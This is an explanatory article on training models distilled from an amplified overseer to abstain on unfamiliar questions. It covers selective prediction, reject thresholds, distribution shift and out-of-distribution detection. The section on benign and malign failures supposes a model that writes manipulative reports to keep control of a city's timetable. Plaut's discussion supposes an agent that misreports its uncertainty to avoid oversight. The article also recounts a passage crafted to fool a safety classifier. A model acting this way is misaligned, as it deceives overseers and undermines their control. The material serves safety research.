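# Abstaining on unfamiliar questions in models distilled from an amplified overseer

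## Amplification, distillation and the option of not answering

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks too big for a person to do or even to judge. Paul Christiano devised it, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported early experiments with it. Every machine-learning system needs a training signal, a way to score what it does. The rules supply one in Go, and people can supply one for labelling photographs. Nobody can directly supply one for managing the security of a large computer network, an example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

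Amplification is a proposal to build a training signal from pieces small enough for people to handle. A slow overseer, made up of a person and many copies of a model, works out answers, and a fast model then learns to give the same answers in one step. The fast model will eventually be asked a question unlike anything the overseer worked on. One proposed safeguard is to train it to give no answer to such questions. Almost nobody has tested this safeguard inside a full amplification scheme, so most of the evidence comes from related work on image classifiers, imitation learning and language models.

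### One round of the loop

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. Christiano and colleagues use this example because the usual training signals fail on it. Human judgment of the whole question may be far from the best possible, and data on how transit systems turn out arrives ten years late. A person therefore splits the question into parts, such as which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. A copy of the current model answers each part, and the parts can be split again. For example, cost can be split into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person reads the answers, decides how much money and how many demolished streets a faster journey is worth, and writes down a verdict.

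This is called amplification, and the person and the copies together are the amplified overseer. Their teamwork can be inefficient as long as it produces a somewhat better verdict than one copy would have reached alone.

It is also slow. In the 2018 experiments a single amplified answer took between three and ten calls to the model. Distillation removes the delay: training takes the original question and the final verdict, discards the subquestions, and adjusts a model until it produces the verdict directly. This is the distilled model. Its copies then become the person's new assistants, and the next round begins. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, puts the loop in one line of pseudocode, where H is the human and A the model:

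A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

At first the copies answer at random, so the person answers only the simple questions they can manage unaided, and the model learns those answers. The copies can then give the person simple answers, which help the person answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too.

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the question-splitting algorithm per task, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of worked examples. To save effort, they trained a second model to imitate the splitting and combining, and used its answers for distillation. The experiments show that the loop can run stably,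 but not whether people can split messy real questions this way, as the paper acknowledges.

### What a good record covers

The checked inputs are the questions that the overseer answered or judged and that the distilled model learned from. Suppose there are ten thousand of them, nearly all about buses and trams in flat inland cities, and the distilled model agrees with the overseer on 99% of fresh questions of the same kind. That rate of agreement may not hold for proposals for cable cars.

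A low error rate over a whole mix of questions may guarantee nothing about a particular class of them. If the model's overall error rate is ε and the class makes up a share p of the mix, the error rate within the class is at most ε/p, because the class can't contain more errors than the whole mix. If harbour cities make up 10% of the mix, a 1% overall error rate guarantees at most 10% errors on harbour cities. If cable cars make up 0.5%, the formula gives 200%, so the model could get every cable-car question wrong and still be 99% accurate overall. For a class that never appears, p is zero and the overall error rate sets no limit on errors within it. An unfamiliar input, in this sense, is a question so unlike the checked inputs that good performance on those gives little evidence about it.

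Models often do generalise well beyond their training questions. The trouble is that the record on checked inputs doesn't show when they will.

One response is to check a wider range of questions. Christiano and colleagues did this in their toy problems by choosing the mix so that every subquestion arising from a question in it also had a reasonable chance of appearing. The subquestions matter because the copies of the model inside the next overseer have to answer them, and a bad subanswer can spoil every answer that depends on it. They wrote that in a realistic setting, the system designer would be responsible for constructing a broad enough mix. That would be hard to do for questions about a world that keeps changing.

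A more capable learner will not always close the gap either. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients, and then one day finds a vase there. Its training data is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The same problem can arise in the transit example. If no checked comparison involved knocking down homes, the overseer's verdicts fit a model that ignores demolition as well as they fit one that treats it as a serious harm. Only more information from the overseer can settle which model is right.

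Retraining on new questions supplies that information, but usually after the model has answered some of them. This delay is tolerable when a bad answer wastes an afternoon, but much less so when it does permanent damage.

### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Christiano distinguished two ways a system could fail when it answers an unfamiliar question, benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system can't handle a novel situation and performs poorly. Its behaviour may be erratic, or an outside attacker may exploit it like a security hole. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended.

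A distilled model that misreads the cable-car plan and gets the cost wrong by a factor of ten has failed benignly. A malign failure would look more like a well-argued report, accurate in its details, that steers the city towards whichever design leaves the model in charge of the timetable.

Benign failures, like human incompetence, can be disastrous if the stakes are high enough. Christiano separates them from malign failures because incompetence doesn't push consistently against what people want, whereas a competent system with the wrong goal does. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but malign failures seemed to him less likely and perhaps avoidable altogether. He described the same priority for iterated amplification as a whole in a comment printed in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research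 Agenda* (2020), writing that it isn't really meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes, only intentional catastrophic actions.

Unfamiliar input can leave an agent's skills intact while leading it to pursue the wrong goal. Plaut describes a small, harmless example in which an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game where the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall, still clearing gaps and dodging enemies. This example involves reinforcement learning and no amplified overseer.

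Christiano added that the line between incompetence and malign behaviour is not always crisp. Suppose a system predicts what people prefer and then searches every possible plan for the one that scores highest on its prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, a powerful search will tend to find the plans where the error matters most, so what looks like incompetence produces a capable optimiser working against the people it was meant to serve. Christiano hoped the line would be sharper for systems that aim to stay correctable by people than for systems that aim at the best possible outcome, but called that hope highly speculative.

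### A third output

Without a safeguard, the distilled model has two possible results on any question: a right answer or a wrong one. "Right" here means the answer the amplified overseer would have given. (The overseer may be mistaken too, and nothing in this safeguard corrects for that.)

The safeguard adds a third result, abstaining. The model can refuse, by returning "I don't know" or an equivalent, or defer, by passing the question to the amplified overseer or a person to answer. Deferring only works if the overseer or a person is still available once the model is in use.

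In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave the overseer a similar-looking option, which was to return the symbol "?" when its subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the network problem, for instance, the overseer asks for the first step on the path from x to y, checks whether that step is next to x, and returns "?" if it isn't. The distilled model trains on these outputs along with the rest, so it can learn to produce "?" as well. But these examples cover only questions that the overseer tried and couldn't resolve. The safeguard is meant for questions the overseer never tried, and imitation alone gives the model no examples of those.

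The safeguard replaces a possible harm with a definite but harmless loss, and it also gives up whatever right answers the model would have given. If the model answers the cable-car question, the answer may be right, a blunder, or a polished argument for something harmful, and the record doesn't show how likely each is. If the model abstains, the city is certain to have no answer and has to get one some other way.

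Abstaining is attractive partly because it requires less of the model than answering well. To answer a question about cable cars, the model must predict what the overseer would conclude, whereas to abstain it only has to detect that the question isn't about buses or trams, and it can err on the side of caution. Whether this is easy enough to learn reliably is an empirical question.

The argument depends heavily on abstention being harmless. A planning office can wait a week, but a system controlling a moving vehicle can't simply stop producing output, so Plaut pairs asking for help with a cautious fallback action to cover the time until help arrives. The approach also fails if the model doesn't abstain when it should. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He replies that he intends the method as part of training an aligned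 agent, not as a way to catch a misaligned one after deployment. That seems a fair reply, though it means the method isn't enough by itself to protect against a model that already has its own goals.

### Unfamiliar, hard and wrong

The instruction "abstain when unsure" does not distinguish between unfamiliar questions, hard questions and wrong answers. Whether a question is unfamiliar depends on what the overseer checked. The cable-car question would be familiar to a model trained on Alpine towns. Whether a question is hard depends on how much work or doubt it involves even for someone with the right experience. Choosing between two bus plans of nearly equal merit is hard in this sense. Whether an answer is wrong is unknown until someone checks it.

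Any combination can occur. In the table below, the model answers every question. Hard questions could appear in all four cells, since a model can also guess right.

| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar question** | A routine comparison of a bus plan and a tram plan | Two evenly matched bus plans, where the model picks the one the overseer would reject |
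| **Unfamiliar question** | Two cable-car bids with the prices stated, where the model names the cheaper | A cable-car plan that the model assesses as if it were a tram, overlooking closures in high wind |

Two research fields are relevant to this table, one to its columns and the other to its rows. Selective prediction studies models that withhold answers they are likely to get wrong, so it concerns the right-hand column. *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to set a threshold on the model's uncertainty and then tabulate predictions by whether they are certain and whether they are correct. The dangerous case is a prediction that is certain but incorrect, because nothing warns the doctor. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that come from a different source than the training data, so it concerns the bottom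 row, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated detecting a classifier's mistakes and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as related problems. They used the same score for both, the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any label. Correctly classified inputs tended to score higher than misclassified or out-of-distribution ones.

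*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that using a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs confuses uncertainty about which label to assign with uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A familiar input can be ambiguous, in which case the model is rightly unsure of its label. And a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has the features that separate the two animals. Its training gave it no reason to learn what makes an aeroplane different from both.

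Unfamiliarity also doesn't determine whether the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the correct label intact, such as a cartoon in place of a photograph, from changes that introduce a new class, for which the model has no correct label. A cat-dog classifier may well label a cartoon cat correctly, but any label it gives an aeroplane will be wrong.

The safeguard needs both kinds of test. With out-of-distribution detection alone, the model would answer the evenly matched bus plans and get some of them wrong, because nothing about them is unusual. Selective prediction alone would catch many of those, but a threshold set on checked inputs reflects how confidence relates to error only on those inputs. That relation may not hold for cable cars, so the model could still give a confident wrong answer about them.

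Malign failures make that second gap more serious. Low confidence is at best a sign of incompetence, and a model that fails malignly is still competent by definition, so there is no particular reason for its confidence to drop. A question's distance from everything the overseer checked is more likely than low confidence to show in advance that the question could cause a malign failure, if anything can.

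## What refusing costs: coverage, error and the threshold

A model that refused every question would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless, so judging the safeguard requires measuring both coverage and selective error. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers itself, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 24 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective error is 3%.

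In most selective systems, the model or a separate detector gives each question a score that should rise with the risk of answering, and the model abstains when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if the score is good, selective error. The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage for every possible threshold. With a good score, the first few refusals remove most of the errors, so the curve drops steeply as coverage falls from 100%. If the score is unrelated to correctness, refusals remove right and wrong answers in proportion, and the curve is flat.

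El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined both quantities formally. Let g(x) be the probability that the model answers question x, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer would be wrong and 0 if it would be right. Averaging over the questions the model will meet,

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective error = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Selective error can rise even as the number of wrong answers falls, because coverage is in the denominator. Suppose a model would make 48 errors on 1,000 questions, and a poor detector makes it refuse 500 of them, which removes only 20 of the errors. That leaves 28 wrong answers out of 500, so selective error rises from 4.8% to 5.6%.

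### Chow's rule

The curve shows which combinations of coverage and error are available, but the choice between them depends on how much harm errors and refusals do. Chi-Keung Chow gave the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a right answer have a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of c. If the chance of a wrong answer is p, answering has an average loss of p, while refusing always has a loss of c. The policy with the lowest average loss is to refuse whenever p is greater than c. If an error does ten times as much harm as a refusal, c is 0.1, and the model should refuse any question on which its chance of error is above 10%.

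Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the refusal rate changes with the threshold. If the threshold moves down slightly from 0.1, the newly refused questions each have about a 10% chance of error, so every hundred extra refusals remove about ten errors and ninety right answers. As the threshold falls further, each additional hundred refusals remove slightly fewer errors and slightly more right answers.

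Chow's rule needs the true value of p, but a system has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. It proposes setting a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. The problem is worse for unfamiliar questions, because the model has little evidence for estimating p.

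An organisation may also be unwilling to decide how many right answers it would give up to avoid one error. It can instead set a maximum selective error and answer as many questions as possible within that limit, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes. But choosing a target of 2%, for example, still means implicitly accepting some number of lost right answers for the last error removed, and that number is worth working out.

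### A thousand questions

Suppose the transit model gets 1,000 questions. 900 are familiar, and it would answer 2% of them wrong. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and it would answer 30% of them wrong. A detector flags 80% of the unfamiliar questions and 5% of the familiar ones, and the model abstains on every flagged question. For simplicity, assume that within each group the detector is equally likely to flag questions the model would get right and questions it would get wrong.

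| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model answers everything | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Abstentions | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Right answers lost | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Errors avoided | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Errors remaining | 17 | 6 | 23 |

Errors fall from 48 to about 23, coverage falls to 87.5%, and selective error falls from 4.8% to 2.6%. More than half of the correct answers lost by abstaining are to unfamiliar questions that the detector correctly flagged. The model would have answered 70% of those questions correctly.

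*I-CALM* (2026), which uses prompts to get language models to abstain on factual questions, points out that lower coverage is not harmful in itself. Abstention is meant to withhold wrong answers, and the harm comes from withholding right ones. Here the model gives up about four right answers for each error it avoids. The 125 refusals result in 25 fewer errors, so in Chow's terms the detector is worth using if an error is more than about five times as bad as a refusal.

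The detector is less useful when unfamiliar questions are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of 1,000 questions and nothing else changes. The detector catches 8 of the 10 unfamiliar questions and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 familiar ones, so about 86% of abstentions are false refusals. Errors fall only from about 23 to 19, and an error now has to be about 17 times as bad as a refusal for the detector to be worth using.

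The next table gives the total cost of each policy, counting one refusal as one unit.

| Cost of one error | 10% unfamiliar, answer everything | 10% unfamiliar, use the detector | 1% unfamiliar, answer everything | 1% unfamiliar, use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 171 | 46 | 96 |
| 10 | 480 | 356 | 228 | 252 |
| 100 | 4,800 | 2,435 | 2,280 | 1,999 |

The city should ignore the detector in both cases if an error is as bad as two refusals, and use it in both if an error is as bad as a hundred. If an error is as bad as ten refusals, the choice depends on how common unfamiliar questions are, which the developer may not know before the model is in use.

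The table also treats all errors as equally bad, but the case for the safeguard rests largely on some errors being worse than others. If unfamiliar questions stay at 1% and an error on a familiar question is only as bad as two refusals, the detector is still worthwhile when an error on an unfamiliar question is worse than about 23 refusals. Someone who thinks a malign failure could do thousands of times as much harm as a missing answer should accept many false refusals, provided the detector catches the questions that would cause such a failure.

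Some refusals are also worse than others. Deferring a question takes some of the overseer's time, while refusing a subquestion may leave every question that depends on it unanswered. The same values assigned to these outcomes can serve as rewards and penalties for training a model to refuse.

### Driving the error to zero

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a model could avoid all errors by refusing some questions while still answering others. They assumed that the labels are all correct and that the true rule belongs to a known class of candidate rules. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples, answers a question when those candidates all agree, and refuses otherwise.

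Suppose the overseer approves a bus line whenever its subsidy per ride is below some fixed limit. The checked inputs include an approval at £2 and a rejection at £3, and any limit between those amounts fits the record. All the rules that fit approve a line at £1.50 and reject one at £4, so the model answers those questions. They disagree at £2.50, so it has to refuse. Its answers are certain to be right, because the true rule is one of the rules that agree.

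El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for a finite class of rules, coverage under this strategy approaches 100% as checked inputs accumulate. With m checked inputs, the upper limit on the share of refusals shrinks in proportion to 1/m. No other strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more. For infinite classes, no such guarantee of coverage is possible in general. They constructed a case with linear classifiers, which weigh several features and draw a straight boundary, where any learner that guarantees zero error must refuse everything. But they also proved that linear classifiers keep substantial coverage when the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

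The guarantee of zero error holds even for a question unlike any in the record, since a unanimous verdict must be right if the true rule is among the candidates. When the questions change, coverage falls instead. But the guarantee requires the true rule to be in the class. If the overseer also cares about demolished homes and every candidate rule depends only on subsidies, they can all give the wrong verdict.

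Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect. By abstaining, a learner can then match the best rule in the class on the questions it answers, and the share it refuses again shrinks as data grows. The learner still makes whatever errors the best rule makes on those questions. The exact method is hard to compute, so they tested an approximation.

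### When the questions change

Developers usually choose a threshold by testing candidates on questions with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For each candidate, it measures the error among the accepted answers in a calibration set and adds a margin for sampling luck. It then keeps the most permissive threshold whose error estimate, including the margin, meets the target. With high probability, selective error on new questions also stays below the target, as long as those questions come from the same source as the calibration set.

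Under that condition thresholds carry over well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split test sets at random, set a threshold on one half to produce a chosen abstention rate, and measured the rate on the other half. The two rates differed by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. However, a random split ensures that the halves are similar, while the questions a model receives in deployment may differ from those used to set its threshold.

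In the 1,000-question example, the guarantee fails when the questions change. With 10% unfamiliar questions, selective error was 2.6%, within a limit of 3%. If half the questions are unfamiliar and the model, detector and threshold stay the same, the model answers 475 familiar questions with 9.5 errors and 100 unfamiliar ones with 30 errors, so selective error rises to 6.9%. If the share stays at 10% but a new kind of unfamiliar question gets past the detector 80% of the time, selective error is 4.4%. Neither failure could be seen in the calibration set, because it contained neither the new mix nor the new kind of question.

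Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT-base, a small language model of the time, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from a dataset called SQuAD. They then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, such as trivia or questions about news articles. The model had no access to that other dataset before the test, but the developer had 2,000 questions from another of the five. The results are averages over all 20 pairings of these two datasets.

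The simplest way to abstain was to refuse when the model's probability for its top answer was low. The alternative was a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicted whether the model's answer was right, using the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The table shows how many questions the model could answer with each method while keeping a given accuracy on those it answered.

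| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another unfamiliar dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The model's own probabilities did badly because the same probability went with different accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions. When the model gave its top answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on the familiar SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. With a single threshold, the model therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones.

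Kamath and colleagues pointed out that refusing every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, because the model answered 40% to 50% of the questions correctly on most of the new datasets. The model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would have given it about 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. That is slightly better than relying on the model's own probability and clearly worse than the calibrator, which could also refuse difficult SQuAD questions and answer easy unfamiliar ones.

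The calibrator's gains were larger when the two unfamiliar datasets resembled each other. Training it on other datasets didn't help much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When Kamath and colleagues had questions from the new dataset itself, retraining the model on them worked better than training a calibrator. If an amplified overseer can answer a sample of the unfamiliar questions, answering them to provide retraining data may be a better use of its time than teaching the model to recognise them.

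Newer work has found a similar pattern in larger models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares training the language model Qwen3-14B to abstain with leaving it fixed and training a separate selector to accept or reject its answers. On questions from the TriviaQA trivia dataset, the selector had higher coverage and lower selective error than the original calibrated filter. The paper does not claim that abstention is reliable across datasets.

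A threshold that no longer fits can also make a model refuse every question. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the Qwen and Gemma models, thresholds calibrated on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro accepted no answers on ARC Challenge, another multiple-choice benchmark. Moving from Natural Questions, a set of open questions, to TriviaQA also produced zero coverage. The paper attributes this to differences between the datasets, but that can't be the whole explanation, because thresholds calibrated on TriviaQA's own labelled questions accepted nothing either.

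The damage can be mild. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds between two benchmarks of factual long-form writing, and the error stayed roughly on target, though the trade-off was worse than on the original benchmark. Predicting which of these outcomes would occur would have required labels from the new questions. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) is designed to allow for a new batch of labelled examples after each change in the inputs.

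### Guarantees for arbitrary questions

Labels for the new questions may not be available in time, so a guarantee that doesn't need them would help. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves one for classifiers with two possible labels. It holds even if an adversary who knows everything about the model chooses the test questions.

The Rejectron algorithm needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test questions. It first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test questions, and refuses every question on which the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining questions until no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a small share, ε, of the test batch.

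This works because the true rule is itself a possible rival. It agrees with the classifier on every training example, because the classifier got those right. If the classifier were still wrong on more than ε of the test batch, the true rule would disagree with it on those questions and the search could not have stopped. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so it seldom refuses fresh questions from the same source.

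The guarantee limits both wrong answers, as a share of all test questions, and refusals, as a share of familiar ones. Both limits shrink roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and also the number of test questions. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of questions that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For a very simple class with d = 10, at 99% confidence, the paper's formula limits errors only to about 57% and refusals of familiar questions to about 29% when n is ten thousand. When n is a million, the limits are about 7% and 3.4%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the √(d/n) rate is, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible for this kind of guarantee.

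The unlabelled test questions are essential because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it thousands of times. Each copy looks normal by itself, and only the large number of near-identical questions is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters, filling half of a test set with slightly altered copies of images that the classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that decides without using the test batch, got the copies wrong. A simplified version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which learned to tell training images from test images, refused to classify most of the copies.

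A distilled model that answers questions one at a time has no batch of questions to check before it answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check afterwards, for example once a day, to flag doubtful answers. This helps if somebody can still reverse the decisions based on those answers.

The guarantee also assumes that the correct answers stay the same, that the true rule belongs to the class, and that the class isn't too flexible. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of questions, it is impossible to guarantee that the rates of errors and of refusals on familiar questions are both below about 3.5%. Amplification may violate the assumption of fixed answers, because each round is supposed to produce a better overseer, whose verdicts may differ from the last one's. The guarantee would therefore apply within one round at most.

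The guarantee's main limitation is that it sets no minimum on how many unfamiliar questions the model answers. The refusal rate on test questions is at most the refusal rate on familiar ones plus the total variation distance between the two sources, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If one question in ten comes from an entirely new source, this adds at most ten percentage points of refusals. If they all do, as when every question is about cable cars, the model may refuse them all. Low coverage also weakens the limit on errors, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the limit is 5% and the model answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

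Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, returned to Chow's fixed price for a refusal. Their method also uses an unlabelled test batch, and it chooses which questions to refuse so as to minimise the worst loss that any rule consistent with the training labels could cause. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the expected loss per question is at most

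c × (distance between the two sources) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

Suppose the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of the penalty for an error, and 10% of the questions come from a new source. The left-hand term is then 0.01, the penalty for refusing exactly the new questions, although the learner isn't told which ones they are. With d = 10 and ten thousand examples, the right-hand term adds about 0.03. This result is much tighter than the 2020 one, partly because it limits the combined penalty for errors and refusals on the test questions without separately limiting refusals on familiar ones.

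Both methods assume that a computer can quickly find the rule in a class that best fits any set of examples, which is very hard even for some simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient complete algorithms for a few basic classes, such as rules with a single straight boundary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an algorithm whose error limit includes a reference rule's error on the test questions. This limit is of little use unless some rule in the class fits both the training questions and the test questions.

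*Learning When to Stop* (2026), which extends the approach to imitation learning, is the closest work to distillation. It argues that a guarantee covering arbitrary changes must either assume some structure in the problem or let the learner abstain in some situations. That supports giving a distilled model the option to abstain. But none of these theorems covers a large language model writing open-ended answers, and it is hard to see what small class of rules would contain an amplified overseer's judgment.

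### A strict filter that cost little

The calculations so far count a refused question as a lost answer. A system that generates text can sometimes discard a bad output and try again, so it can be cautious and lose far fewer answers.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in a project that Christiano proposed. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. If the estimate was above the threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

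The threshold was extremely strict, at around 0.2%. The classifier rejected about a quarter of random story snippets and 50–60% of the sentences the model proposed. Yet human raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The small loss is partly by design, because Ziegler and colleagues looked for the strictest threshold that kept this figure above 48%. Within that limit, the filter could be surprisingly strict. On ordinary test stories, it missed only two or three of 2,447 injurious snippets.

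In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that measuring quality was necessary because a classifier could otherwise score perfectly by calling everything unsafe. But the result transfers poorly to a distilled model that abstains. A story has many acceptable next sentences, so rejecting half of them adds little more than computing time. A question about the cost of a cable car may have only one right answer, and if the filter rejects it, sampling again won't help. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of their reliability to the strict thresholds that the story task allowed, and said that others would need to test whether the same holds for open-ended generation in general.

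Later that year, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) said that the project had fallen well short of its aim of a system that never produced an injury, and that the original announcement had been too positive in tone. Training on deliberately difficult examples had not reduced the failure rate on random ones. A colleague using the project's rewriting tools took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

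The quality measurement still holds, but these reservations change how much it matters. On ordinary stories, the filter worked well and reduced quality only a little. Its most blatant failure came on unusual text written to fool it. A threshold strict enough to reject that text would also have discarded more ordinary sentences. The team had estimated the loss of quality at each threshold before choosing one, and a threshold that strict would no longer have met its 48% limit.

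## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

A distilled model can abstain when a score passes a threshold. That score should rise as questions become less like those the overseer checked. Researchers have built such scores from the likelihood of an input, its distance from known inputs, disagreement between models, a model's confidence and its internal state. They tested these scores on image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models, but not inside an amplification scheme.

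A common way to grade these scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

### Likelihood of the input

A generative model learns to produce data like its training data, and many generative models can calculate how probable a given input is. A developer could train such a model on the text of the checked questions and have the distilled model abstain whenever a new question is very improbable under the generative model. Questions about cabin spacing and wind closures would contain phrases that rarely occur in a record of buses and trams.

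Detecting unfamiliar images by flagging those a generative model gives low likelihood can fail badly. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) discusses models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, that give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of the kind they trained on. Models trained on pictures of clothing do the same with handwritten digits. In both cases, this kind of detector does worse than guessing.

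One explanation is that a very probable input can still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur, because nearly every sequence has about 600 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. This worked in many of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of generative model.

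Zhang and colleagues think the models' probability estimates are wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, however many pictures they drew, so its true probability there should be zero. They also show that a model can generate good images and still make this mistake. One common type of generative model mostly learns how neighbouring pixels relate, which reveals little about what a picture shows.

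Li and colleagues show that even a perfect generative model can be the wrong tool when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, so better models may not be enough. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 86%. A model that wrongly places the familiar numbers far to the left would rank every number by how far right it lies, which is the best possible ranking, with an AUROC of about 92%. Detection depends on how probable an input is under the unfamiliar source relative to the familiar one, and a model of the familiar inputs estimates only the second probability.

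### Distance from the checked inputs

A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called features, before producing an answer. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar features. A developer can therefore record the features of the checked inputs and measure how far a new input's features are from them.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Let e(x) be the features of input x, μ_c the average features of training class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance to the nearest class is

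d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each difference relative to the normal amount of variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a new question is 10 units from the average on both. The first feature adds only 1 to the squared distance, because a 10-unit gap is ordinary for it, and the second adds 100. In the transit example, the classes could be bus questions and tram questions. A model that writes open-ended answers has no ready-made classes, so the developer would have to choose some or treat the whole record as one class.

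This approach fails if the network never learned the features that distinguish the new input. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

They also measured how much of the error comes from missing features and how much from using the features badly. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and trained a linear classifier on their features for familiar and unfamiliar images, each labeled as one or the other. Even with these labels, which a real detector wouldn't have, the linear classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets, so no detector using the same features could either.

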